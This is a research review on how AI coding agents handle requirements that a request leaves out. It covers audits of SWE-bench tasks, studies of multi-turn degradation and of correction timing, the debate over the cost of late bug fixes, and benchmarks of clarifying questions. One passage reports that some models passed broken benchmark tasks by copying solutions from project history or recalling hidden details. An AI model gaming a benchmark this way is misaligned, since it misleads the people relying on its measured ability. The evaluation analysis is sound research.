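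Some tests required implementation details that the description did not mention. Others checked for behaviour that the description left out and that nobody could reasonably infer. OpenAI tried to exclude gaps that a developer could fill by studying nearby code and the project's conventions. The engineers' verdicts are therefore the closest thing here to a human baseline, although the engineers judged the tasks rather than attempting them. The audit also found descriptions that pointed to the wrong behaviour. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description specified one space and the hidden test required two.

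The tasks come from past changes to real projects, which contributors and maintainers often discussed at length. The benchmark uses the written description and the tests, but a description that was enough for people who could discuss it may not be enough on its own.

OpenAI had found similar flaws in the older benchmark. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. In 18.8% of them, the tests checked functionality that the description did not mention. For example, one description reported a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three. In another 35.5%, the tests accepted only one way of writing the code. In one of these, a user had asked for a program's diagrams of Python code to show data types, but the tests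 failed any solution without a function named get_annotation, which the description never mentioned.

These two cases are different kinds of failure. The other two mathematical faults violated requirements that somebody had, even though this request left them out. The user who wanted better diagrams had no reason to care what a function inside the program was called. A program that used a different name would have met all her requirements and still failed the benchmark.

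Some models passed such tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called edit_only that the description didn't ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from the release notes of Django, the web framework used in the task.

The published scores also show that models can pass some broken tasks. The best result on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The model with the 80.3% score failed only 144 tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 that the agents and the researcher judged broken. It may have guessed or remembered the missing details, and some of the tests were too lenient to catch a wrong solution. According to The Decoder, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis also found that some models had copied solutions from the projects'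 history.

An earlier and smaller audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, looked at 100 random tasks, partly with Claude's help, and found that lenient tests were the most common problem. One task was to let users register with an invitation and no email address, but the tests always supplied an address, so an agent that ignored the only new requirement could have passed. Because lenient tests pass some wrong solutions and overly strict tests fail some correct ones, a benchmark's failure rate doesn't measure how often agents miss what a competent reader would have understood.

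### Work other than code

There is much less evidence about other kinds of work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and finance. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Other experts then compared each AI result with a professional's, with neither labeled.

The original requests were detailed, and graders considered 89% of them well specified. To test the effect of giving less context, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length on average. The short versions left out where to find particular data in the attached files, how to approach the problem and exactly how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse with them and struggled to work out the context.

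This fits the results from software, but it is weaker evidence about unstated requirements. Saying where to find a number or how to approach a problem helps the person doing the work but doesn't set a condition on the result. Patwardhan and colleagues also do not report how well professionals would have done with the short requests. An accountant who didn't know which spreadsheet to use might have struggled too, although she could have asked.

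Another experiment in the same study is more encouraging. Experts who preferred the human's work to GPT-5's often did so because of formatting errors. More than half of GPT-5's PDF files contained black squares, a defect that no client would think to rule out in a request. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote one general instruction for all the tasks, which told the model to convert its files to images, look at them and correct any problems. The share of runs in which it inspected its own files rose from 15% to 97%, and the black squares disappeared. Serious formatting errors in PowerPoint files fell from 86% to 64%, and the model's win rate against professionals rose by five points. Requirements that apply to every task can therefore go into one general instruction.

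Such an instruction can't cover facts about a particular client. GDPval leaves out tasks that involve extensive tacit knowledge or communication between people, so it doesn't test whether a model would learn what the clinic's receptionist knows. Its results probably understate how much missing context matters in ordinary office work.

### What agents work out for themselves

METR published some of the code from its 2025 study, which shows how the agent filled gaps in real requests. One request was for a function that performs an operation on every item in a list, but it didn't specify what the function should return or how it should handle empty places in the list. The agent sensibly returned the original list and skipped the empty places, but the developer's version returned nothing and did not skip them. The tests covered neither point, and METR's reviewer couldn't tell from the request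 which behaviour was right, although he believed that JavaScript normally skips empty places.

In another task, the developers of Hypothesis wanted the tool to support type aliases, which are new names for existing data types. Users can register their own rules for generating test data of a given type. The agent's version handled ordinary aliases but ignored any rule registered for an alias, so it failed two tests. The request did not mention these rules, but a developer had commented with a link to the code for a similar feature, suggesting that the new one should work in much the same way.

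When the agent wrote a function for cutting up text that contains emoji, it also overlooked a library function that counted the characters, and wrote its own routine for finding and counting them. Its program gave the same results as the developer's, but the project would have had more code to maintain.

In these examples, the agent did best where a common convention supplied the missing requirement, and worse where the project had its own conventions, even when the information was in the code or one link away. Three examples from one older model can't establish a rule, but they fit what Ji and colleagues found. Larger models that read more of the project may close part of this gap.

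AI agents can't find what nobody has recorded, such as the clinic's assumption that no two households share a phone number. An agent with access to the client file could test that assumption, but only if it identified the need to.

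## Does a misunderstanding cost more the later it is found?

Correcting the assumption that no two households share a phone number takes about a minute while the clinic's manager is still writing her request. Once the program is in use, the same correction may mean changing the code, fixing the client file and apologising to a woman who missed her appointment. Software textbooks have long said that a requirements error can cost up to 100 times as much to fix after delivery as at the start. If that holds for AI, people should put a lot of work into a request before an agent starts, but if AI makes rebuilding almost free, they could try something, look at it and try again.

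### The hundredfold claim

Barry Boehm, of the American defence contractor TRW, first reported in 1976 that errors cost more to fix the later they are found, and he drew the best-known curve of this effect in *Software Engineering Economics* (1981). The curve rises about 100-fold for large projects before the customer receives the program, and is flatter for small ones. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) reports that his data came from large systems of the 1970s at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs.

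A misunderstanding found late is usually said to cost more because other work has come to depend on it. McConnell (2001), in *An Ounce of Prevention*, pointed out that changing one sentence of a specification can mean changing hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of documentation. The highest published figure he had seen was that requirements errors that reached users cost 50 to 200 times as much to fix as those caught early.

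Boehm later qualified the claim himself. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, Boehm and Basili (2001) wrote that fixing a problem after delivery is "often 100 times more expensive". They added "often" because the ratio for small, noncritical systems was closer to 5. Good architecture could also lower the ratio for large systems by confining most fixes to small, self-contained parts of the program. Their example was a million-line military system in which design changes took only about twice the effort of changes to code and tests, according to Menzies and colleagues.

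The clinic's program is small and noncritical, so the lower figure applies, which makes early checking worth much less. Suppose checking a requirement takes ten minutes and fixing an error at that stage takes another ten. At a ratio of 5, the late fix takes 50 minutes, so the check saves time on average only if the requirement has more than a 25% chance of being wrong. At a ratio of 100, a chance of about 1% is enough.

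### Looking for the data

Laurent Bossavit, a programmer, tried to find the measurements behind the claim. TechWell's *What Does It Really Cost to Fix a Software Defect?* (2013) quotes him as saying that the evidence for Boehm's curve "just isn't up to any reasonable standard of 'research'". According to Bossavit, Boehm misrepresented the few studies he cited, one of which had found a 2:1 ratio in the opposite direction. In *The Leprechauns of Software Engineering*, Bossavit lists the curve among several beliefs that began as reasonable guesses and came to be treated as fact as authors cited one another.

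One of Bossavit's examples, in the post *Diseased disciplines*, is a bar chart that many authors credit to a 1999 presentation by Robert Grady. It shows the cost of correcting a requirements error rising from one project phase to the next. Bossavit found a copy of the presentation, but its chart covered only errors found after release and compared them by when they were made. Errors in the specification were the most expensive to fix, and errors made during testing were the least expensive. In an earlier article, apparently about the same study, Grady admitted that the study had not recorded fix times accurately and had borrowed averages from other studies.

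If the fix times in Grady's chart had been real measurements, it would still support a weaker claim, that specification errors are the worst ones to leave until release. According to its label, the chart compares the cost of a fix after release with the cost of a fix made soon after the error.

Another popular set of numbers puts the cost of fixing a design error at 1 unit during design, 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. *Degrees of intellectual dishonesty* (Bossavit, writing as Morendil, 2016) traces these numbers to a textbook by Roger Pressman, whose source was the notes for a 1981 IBM training course. Later authors cited "IBM" instead of Pressman, which made the numbers sound like research.

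Weak citations don't make a claim false. One reader with 35 years' experience replied to Bossavit that he had once had IBM reports with figures of the same order of magnitude, and Bossavit asked to see them. The reader also argued that the extra cost of a released bug is obvious once you add up the support calls, the fix and the retesting.

A commenter on the other post argued that nobody needs statistics to know that the more work is built on a bad decision, the more it costs to redo. He also noted that even good data would have a flaw, because errors that go unnoticed for a long time tend to be in complicated code, where any fix is expensive. If late errors cost more on average, part of the difference may come from the kind of error rather than the delay.

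### Stopwatch data from 171 projects

Before testing the claim on new data, Menzies and colleagues looked for older evidence. They found nine sources with data from real projects, but could not check the original data points in any of them. They also examined nine "studies" of error costs cited in a NASA report. Only Boehm's book contained real project data, and several of the others were made-up examples.

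Their own data came from 171 commercial projects between 2006 and 2014, at 45 organisations in six countries. Most were small, with a median team of six people and a median length of 61 days. All of them used the Team Software Process, a method in which developers log their working time with a stopwatch tool and check their work at every stage. For each error, the developers recorded when it was made and when it was removed. Two of the four researchers worked for the institute that promotes the method.

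The table shows how many minutes the projects took to fix a requirements error, depending on where they found it. Nine out of ten fixes took no longer than the time in the last column.

| Found during | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements review (by the author) | 13 | 42 |
| Requirements inspection (by a group) | 12 | 40 |
| Design review | 10 | 34 |
| Design inspection | 9 | 38 |
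| Code inspection | 13 | 45 |
| Unit test | 10 | 40 |
| Integration test | 33 | 95 |
| System test | 24 | 126 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The study's only significant rise was for errors made during planning, whose median fix time went from 8 minutes in requirements review to 24 in unit tests. Menzies and colleagues concluded that the old effect may be a relic of the punch-card era, or may occur only in very large systems or where teams lack modern methods and tools.

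The data rule out a 40-fold or 100-fold rise in fix time for a typical error in projects like these, but a smaller rise is still possible. The middle half of the fix times for requirements errors found in system testing spanned 108 minutes, so at least a quarter of those fixes took 108 minutes or more, while nine in ten fixes during requirements review took 42 minutes or less. The test could easily miss a real doubling or tripling when times vary this much and the group may include as few as 30 errors.

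The measurement method may also hide some errors that took a long time to fix. Menzies and colleagues divided the time spent on each planned piece of work by the number of errors fixed in it, so a serious misunderstanding handled in the same session as ten typing mistakes would appear quick to fix. The constant checking also removed 44% of all errors before coding began, which may have prevented the effect the study was designed to detect.

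The largest gap is that the data stop before delivery, while the hundredfold claim is about fixes made after it. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older sources also reported steep rises before delivery, which should have appeared in their data. The evidence for the period after delivery is little more than recollection. Engineers at Toshiba and IBM told a workshop that late fixes on large projects cost 137 and 117 times as much as early ones, but they did not provide the data.

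There is no fixed multiplier for how much more effort a misunderstanding takes to fix when it is found late. In a small program still in development, a requirements error found late seems to take at most a few times more effort to fix than one found early. The argument for larger increases is strongest where a lot of other work depends on the error or people are already using the result.

### Four costs of a late discovery

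In the 1970s, requirements and testing could be months apart. An agent can go through all the phases in an hour, so when the tests at the end expose an error, hardly anything else depends on it yet. On the other hand, a manager working alone may start using the program the same afternoon, without any of the inspections that caught so many errors in the 171 projects. To see which effect matters more, it helps to divide the cost of a late discovery into four parts:

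- *Rerunning*: the agent does the work again with the corrected request.
- *Reviewing again*: a person checks the new result.
- *Undoing*: somebody repairs whatever has come to depend on the old result, such as records, reports or other programs.
- *Outside effects*: the wrong result has already affected people or systems, and no change to the program can take that back. A text message can't be unsent.

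Suppose an agent costs a dollar for every ten minutes of work and a person's time costs a dollar a minute. In a ten-minute task, the clinic's manager asks for a fee for late cancellations without defining "late". The agent requires 48 hours' notice, but the clinic's rule is 24. In an eight-hour task, the agent builds the whole reminder program and lets clients cancel by text, but the manager wanted them to phone so that the receptionist could offer another date.

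She may notice the mistake when she first checks the result, or only after two weeks of use. By then, 60 clients have disputed the fee in the short task, or 60 have cancelled by text in the long one and the receptionist has to phone them. At four minutes each, the calls take 240 minutes in either case. Staff also spend 30 minutes correcting fee records after the short task and three hours repairing the appointment book after the long one. All the numbers are invented, and costs are in dollars.

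| Cost | Ten-minute task, found at first check | Ten-minute task, found after two weeks | Day-long task, found at first check | Day-long task, found after two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning | 1 | 1 | 48 | 48 |
| Reviewing again | 5 | 5 | 120 | 120 |
| Undoing | 0 | 30 | 0 | 180 |
| Outside effects | 0 | 240 | 0 | 240 |
| **Total** | **6** | **276** | **168** | **588** |
| Total if agents were free | 5 | 275 | 120 | 540 |

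A misunderstanding in a ten-minute task costs about as much as a cup of coffee if somebody checks the work before using it, so there is little reason to worry over the wording of the request. A misunderstanding in a day-long task is expensive even if the manager catches it at once, mainly because she has to read everything again. But if the mistake in the ten-minute task is found only after two weeks of use, it costs more than the one caught at the first check of the day-long task, because the number of affected clients doesn't depend on how long the agent worked.

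If agents were free, a misunderstanding on the day-long task would cost 48 dollars less, a saving of 29% if it is found at the first check but only 8% if it is found after two weeks. Late discovery would then cost 4.5 times as much as early discovery, up from 3.5 times. For the ten-minute task, the ratio would rise from 46 to 55. Cheaper code lowers the total cost but increases the relative advantage of finding the mistake early, because it removes an expense that early and late discovery share.

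The example assumes that the agent starts over and that the manager reads everything again. An agent could often repair its first version instead, leaving less to review. However, experiments with conversations show that repair works less well than one might expect.

### Conditions that arrive one at a time

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a language model is given the conditions of a task gradually. They took 600 complete instructions from existing tests and split each into pieces. In one instruction, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to have 60. He gains 12 an hour, so the answer is five hours. A model that hasn't yet been told about the melting may answer three hours, and must then correct that answer when it is given the missing fact.

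Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. It could choose the piece that best fitted the conversation, such as one that answered a question. The conversation ended when the tested model answered correctly or the user had nothing left to reveal, so a model could have several attempts. For comparison, the researchers also gave the models the original instruction in one message and, separately, all the pieces as a list in one message. Results on the list show whether splitting the text did any harm by itself.

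Fifteen models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, took part in more than 200,000 simulated conversations on six kinds of task. The table gives GPT-4.1's average scores out of 100.

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a Python function | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Writing a database query | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calling other programs | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
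| Solving a word problem | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Describing a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summarising documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all the models and tasks, scores fell by an average of 39% when the instruction arrived one piece at a time. With all the pieces in one message, the models kept 95% of their original scores, so the wording of the pieces explains little of the loss. Strong models lost about as much as weak ones, and the two reasoning models did no better than the rest. The models could still do well on a good run, but they became much less reliable, and the best and worst runs for the same instruction were typically 50 points apart.

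Laban and colleagues found that the models often proposed a full solution too soon, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied on their own earlier answers. The models also gave too little weight to what the user had said in the middle of the conversation. With GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the loss appeared even when the instruction came in only two parts.

A further test on four of the tasks shows how much harm the earlier answers can do. GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received all the pieces in one message and 59.1 when they arrived one at a time. When the user repeated all the pieces at the end of a gradual conversation, it scored 76.6, still 14 points lower than when it read the same list with no conversation before it. Opening a new conversation with all the conditions listed therefore looks like a better remedy than adding another correction. This means redoing the work, but AI makes that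 easy.

The simulated user is not much like a real one, since people seldom hold back every condition and release one per message. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that this can seem adversarial, but think they have underestimated the problem because their conversations always ended with enough information to solve the task. Later work has kept the simulated user. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) applies the set-up to questions that a model answers from retrieved documents, with instructions that describe the simulated user as "inherently lazy".

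The newest models in the 2025 experiment are also more than a year old. *Found in Conversation* (2026) suggests that developers can train much of the weakness away. After Llama 3.1 8B was trained to wait until it had enough information, its score on gradual conversations rose from 44.7% to 71.7%. The researchers call the problem "largely closeable" but note that their tests were small. No one seems to have published a rerun of the original tasks with the strongest models of 2026.

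### Telling an agent what it should have known

In a conversation about snowballs, the model has no files or systems to change. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the situation of correcting an agent while it works. The researchers took 84 requests, each missing one piece of information, and supplied it after the agent had taken 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the number of actions a fully informed agent needed. The information arrived as a casual message, such as a reminder that the file should be in a different format. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and, on some tasks, DeepSeek V3.2.

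The effect depended on what was missing. The next table covers short tasks in which agents used outside tools. "Goal" means the request didn't make clear what to produce, and "input" means it didn't specify which data to use. Each score is the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| When the agent learned the missing fact | Goal | Input |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
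| After 10% of the work | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Agents that learned the goal almost at once did nearly as well as agents that had it in the request. Those that learned it after 30% of the work got only a quarter of the benefit, and those that learned it after 70% got none. Missing input did less damage at first because agents could find some of it by exploring. For the clinic, telling the agent halfway through that the reminders should go to households, not individual clients, would probably be worse than telling it late which copy of the client file to use.

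A fully informed agent needed only 6 to 20 actions for these tasks, so "10%" means after the first or second action and "30%" means after the sixth at the latest. The agents therefore committed to an approach within a few steps. Some groups contained as few as five combinations of model and task, so the exact scores are uncertain.

Gulati and colleagues explain the decline with a simple model. Let V(0) be the value of the information at the start and C(t) the share of the actions up to time t that depended on it. The value left at time t is then at most

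V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

because the agent can't take back what it has already done. For the goal, V(0) is 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. If half of the agent's actions so far depended on the goal, the correction can recover at most 0.20. That assumption suits text messages and payments better than code, which an agent can usually restore to an earlier version.

The results for repairing real software fit this distinction. When the request left out a rule that the result had to obey, agents succeeded 56% of the time if they never learned the rule and 81% of the time if they had it from the start. Learning it after 90% of the work still raised success to 68%, about half the full improvement. However, some of these tasks needed only one action, so the 10% and 90% points were the same moment, which makes late information look more useful than it is.

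This result also contradicts the claim in the paper's summary that supplying any type of information after the midpoint is worse than never supplying it. Late information about the goal made practically no difference, and only late information about the input seems to have done harm.

Wasted work grew steadily as the correction came later. Gulati and colleagues counted an action as wasted if the agent took it before the correction and a fully informed agent had not taken it. They call this count an upper limit, since some of those actions may have helped the agent understand the task. They did not measure how much work it would have taken to repair the failed results.

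### What the logs leave out

Records of real work show that developers discard much of the code that agents write. Tang and colleagues describe how *SWE-chat*, a collection of public coding-agent sessions, tracks the share of agent-written code that survives into the versions developers finally save. That share was 44.3% in the April 2026 release and 59.4% in the September release (*SWE-chat*, 2026). The newer release covers more than three times as many sessions and a different mix of tools, so agents may not have improved that much. Developers also throw away code for good reasons, for example after trying two designs. In one session that went badly, the agent kept adjusting the wrong setting of an animation after the user had corrected it, much like the models that stuck with their early answers.

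Rejected pull requests are another sign of wasted work. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) counts 4,274 rejections among 11,048 finished pull requests by agents in popular projects, or 39%. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), 64.1% of rejected pull requests had closed without any explanation. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) sorted 600 rejections by hand. The most common reason was that no person had given the change a meaningful review, and only 13 (2%) were due to problems such as a misread instruction. One reviewer complained "This is a LOT to review" and asked for smaller changes. These counts would not include a misunderstanding in a change that nobody read.

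Most recorded misunderstandings do limited damage. Tang and colleagues found that 90.5% of the episodes in which a developer corrected an agent took effort and reduced trust but did no irreversible harm to a system. That figure is uncertain, because the language model that judged severity agreed with experts only 64% of the time and a chat log ends before most outside effects appear. Damage was more likely to spread beyond the task to the project or outside systems when agents worked from the command line.

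Finding out when an error was discovered is even harder. Programmers save their work in "commits", and *Between the Commits* (2026) points out that an error the agent makes and fixes before a commit leaves no trace in the project's history. Session transcripts contain more, but Claude sometimes breaks code on purpose to check that a test will catch it, and this looks the same as a real error in the test results. Telling the two apart requires reading what the agent wrote at the time.

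Nobody seems to have measured how the cost of a misunderstanding changes the later it is found in work done by AI. Laban and colleagues and Gulati and colleagues measured whether the work succeeded, and the logs count corrections and discarded code but don't show how old each mistake was when it was found. To measure the cost, researchers could plant the same misunderstanding in many copies of a project and reveal it at different times, either before the agent starts, at the first check, after further work depends on it, or after release. They would record the agent's costs and the minutes people spent on reviewing and repairs. Paying people to do the reviewing would be expensive, though running the agent many times would be cheap.

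## Do clarifying questions prevent the failures?

Agents do better when they get a missing condition at the start rather than halfway through, so the obvious way to handle a gap in a request is to ask about it before starting work. Requirements engineers have long worked this way, and much of their training is about asking good questions.

Interviewers usually prepare a script. For their experiment with AI-assisted interviews, Singhal and colleagues collected the field's advice on how to write one. The interviewer begins with questions that would suit any project, such as who will use the program, and then covers particular topics in a sensible order. Questions should be open, short, free of jargon and asked one at a time. Follow-up questions should clarify vague remarks or draw out concrete detail. They should not be about how to build the program, because a client such as the clinic's manager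 can say what should happen when an animal dies but has no opinion on databases. At the end, the interviewer sums up so that the client can correct mistakes.

Beginning interviewers often ask generic or leading questions, let ambiguous answers pass and miss assumptions. If an interviewer asks the receptionist "You'd like clients to cancel by text, wouldn't you?", she will say yes, and the interviewer won't learn why the manager wants clients to phone.

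Singhal and colleagues compared 21 interviewers who had no training but used an AI assistant with 22 who had an hour of training and no assistant. The assistant wrote the script, tracked which topics had come up and suggested follow-up questions. Interviewers with the assistant asked 3.43 follow-ups per topic, against 1.15 for the trained group, but covered 9.6 topics instead of 14.5. The requirements collected with the assistant were slightly more detailed. Nobody built anything from these interviews, so we don't know which group's requirements were better.

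An AI agent that asks clarifying questions itself needs to notice that something is missing, choose a question whose answer matters, and use the answer. An agent can be good at one of these and bad at another.

### Noticing the gap

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, tested all three abilities on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o rewrote each problem as a short summary without the details a programmer would need. To test noticing, the researchers randomly gave agents either the original or the summary and let them ask questions. The mildest instruction told agents to ask if anything was unclear, and the strongest said that their success depended on having all the details. The table shows how often each model asked, in per cent.

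| Model | Mild instruction: summary | Mild instruction: original | Strong instruction: summary | Strong instruction: original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56 | 8 | 82 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19 | 0 | 90 | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3 | 0 | 34 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69 | 30 | 6 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43 | 46 | 94 | 93 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A good agent would ask about nearly every summary and almost none of the originals. Claude Sonnet 4 came closest, but only with the strong instruction. With the mild one, it started work on 44% of the summaries without asking a question. Llama asked about complete and incomplete requests equally often, so its questions didn't indicate that information was missing. DeepSeek-V2 asked much less often when told more strongly to ask, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked.

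The test made missing information easier to notice than it usually is. GPT-4o was instructed to make the summaries too abstract for an agent to solve, and they looked very different from the originals. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that real incomplete reports contain more code, error messages and links than these summaries do. But the test was strict in counting only questions from the first three turns, so an agent that discovered the gap later, while reading the code, got no credit. In the experiment by Akli and colleagues, where only one condition was missing, models were poor at noticing it.

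The models in the table are from 2024 and 2025. Researchers have since tried training models to ask clarifying questions, and *CLEAT* (2026) reports one attempt. Its model asked about 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether a question was necessary in 84% of all cases, including those with clear instructions. The 84% figure is more informative, since Llama's asking rate under the strong instruction was even higher than 85.6%.

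### Questions worth answering

In a separate test, Vijayvargiya and colleagues told the agents that the request was incomplete and required them to ask clarifying questions. Another copy of GPT-4o played the person who had reported the problem. It had the original report, the developers' discussion of it and the list of files that needed changing, and it answered "I don't have that information" to any question these didn't cover.

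Claude Sonnet 4 asked about 4 questions per problem and Qwen 3 Coder about 6, but by a rough measure, the answers added nearly the same amount of information to the summary. The Claude Sonnet models looked through the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Qwen 3 Coder and DeepSeek-V2 asked immediately, including about things they could have found in the code. Some of DeepSeek-V2's questions were too technical for the user to answer, a mistake interviewers learn to avoid. Claude Haiku 3.5 asked three questions from the same template for every problem, and Llama's questions were too general, such as whether any workarounds existed.

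Newer tests include the interviewer's advice in their instructions. *SWE-Clar* (2026) instructs its questioning agent to inspect the client's existing code, ask about one decision at a time, offer reasonable options and avoid opening with a generic questionnaire. It also warns the agent that existing behaviour is "evidence, not proof" of what the client now wants. At the clinic, an agent that copied the old reminders would keep sending one per animal.

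ClarifyGPT (2024), an older technique, had a model write several programs for one request and asked the user about where their behavior differed. *CONTRA* (2026), a successor that uses each answer to decide whether to ask again, reports that ClarifyGPT asked many unnecessary questions.

Asking too many questions can do harm as well as waste time. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which studied 700 incomplete programming tasks, points out that unnecessary questions fill the agent's context with irrelevant or unusable answers, which can cancel out the benefit of the useful answers.

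### Using the answers

When Vijayvargiya and colleagues made the agents ask questions, every model solved significantly more problems than it had with the summary alone, with relative gains of up to 74%, but fewer than it had with the original text. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many problems as it had with the original, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 up to 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 54%. Claude Sonnet 4 also took more steps when it asked questions, averaging 75 compared with 65 without them.

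Some agents made little use of the answers they got. In 19% of the problems, Qwen 3 Coder asked which files to change and users told it, but it then searched the code and found the same files itself. It solved 52% of those problems and 55% of the others. The problems where it asked may have been harder, but the answer evidently didn't help much. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of the problems where it asked for the files and 38% of those where it didn't.

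In *ICAE-Bench*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on building a program from a loose description, a much larger job than repairing a reported fault. They started from 480 open-source projects in 12 programming languages and wrote a detailed requirements document for each, based on how the existing program behaved. They then cut each document to a short request, on average about 4% of the original length, which left out a little over 20 details. A request for a file parser, for instance, wouldn't list all the formats it must read. The agent could ask a simulated user up to 16 questions, and the model DeepSeek-V3.2 matched each question to prepared answers. Tests then compared the new program's output with that of the original.

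The table shows the results for six models in Claude Code. A question "missed" if it matched none of the prepared answers.

| Model | Questions asked | Questions that missed (%) | Omitted points recovered (%) | Test cases passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.0 | 21.6 | 69.6 | 38.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.3 | 20.4 | 73.7 | 37.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9 | 28.1 | 56.3 | 27.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 15.2 | 28.1 | 63.9 | 26.6 |
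| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.2 | 24.2 | 57.7 | 21.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 11.3 | 28.5 | 44.3 | 0.8 |

The agents were much better at getting answers than at building the right program. The two best models recovered about 70% of the omitted points but passed fewer than 40% of the test cases. No model passed every test on more than 13 of the 480 projects. Models that recovered more points generally passed more tests, but a stronger model would be better at both, so we can't tell from the table how much the answers contributed. MiniMax's score has little to do with requirements, because many of its programs didn't run or lacked the script that the tests needed.

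Peng and colleagues separated the two problems on the 50 smallest projects by giving the agents the short request with all the prepared answers attached, so that there was nothing left to ask. Four of the six models did worse with this than with the original document, which presented the same information in an orderly form. The choice of coding tool also mattered a great deal. GPT-5.5 passed 53.3% of the test cases on these projects in Claude Code and 31.5% in OpenHands, although it recovered slightly more of the omitted points in OpenHands.

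The experiment also varied how many questions GLM-5.1 could ask. The model passed 22.9% of test cases with 8 questions, 37.4% with 16 and 34.4% with 24, though it recovered more of the omitted points with each increase. The drop from 16 to 24 may be chance, but the extra questions clearly didn't raise the pass rate. No run allowed fewer than 8 questions, so the experiment doesn't show how the agents would have done without asking any.

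GLM-5.1 improved most when it received the same information in a different form. The prepared answers included examples of inputs and correct outputs. When Peng and colleagues also put these examples into the project as files ready to run, its score rose from 37.4% to 61.8%, even though its questions recovered slightly fewer of the omitted points. The examples were among the scored test cases, which explains part of the rise, but the agent also did better on cases it had never seen. With the files, it could run its program, see a wrong result and fix it, whereas a prose answer is easy to lose track of two hours later.

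### How often agents ask in practice

In these experiments the agents knew that they could ask questions. In the public logs in *SWE-chat*, where developers use agents for their own work, the agents rarely stop to ask, and users correct them afterwards instead. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and objected to its output in another 45.7%. These users are early adopters who chose to publish their sessions, so others may behave differently.

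Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on a much larger sample, millions of interactions with Claude Code and the company's API. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, according to a summary posted by CFA UK, a society of investment professionals. TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its AI agent tool calls are to do* adds that Claude Code asked about twice as many questions on complex tasks as on simple ones. This is compatible with the *SWE-chat* logs, because people seldom interrupt, so Claude Code can ask twice as often as they do and still ask rarely.

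Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents* reports that only 13% of Claude Code's stops were to clarify something vague, while 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and 21% were to get diagnostic information. Offering a choice can also settle an unstated requirement if the options differ in ways the user cares about, but the agent has to notice that there is a choice. When people interrupted the agent, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context (32%), which it had presumably not asked for.

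There is only indirect evidence on how many questions people will tolerate. In Anthropic's data, new users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, so they seem to prefer stepping in when they see a problem to answering frequent prompts. However, approving a command differs from answering a question about the goal, and a user who has to object in nearly half of all turns might well accept a question that prevented one of those objections.

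### When a question is worth asking

The rule for whether a requirement is worth stating also works for questions. If *q* is the cost of a question, *p* the chance that the agent would otherwise get the point wrong, and *R* the cost of redoing the work, then the agent should ask when

q < p × R

Suppose the clinic's manager takes two minutes to read and answer a question, and each minute costs a dollar. The costs of redoing the work come from the invented example of late discovery, in which the agent either adds a cancellation fee or builds the whole reminder program.

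| Task | Mistake found | Cost of redoing | Ask if the chance of a mistake is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | At first check | $6 | 33% |
| Ten minutes | After two weeks | $276 | 0.7% |
| Day-long | At first check | $168 | 1.2% |
| Day-long | After two weeks | $588 | 0.3% |

For a short task whose result the manager will check immediately, the agent should ask only if it has serious doubt. In the other three cases, even a small doubt justifies a question. These thresholds for asking assume that the answer resolves the doubt. If a quarter of questions get no useful answer, as in *ICAE-Bench*, the thresholds rise by a third.

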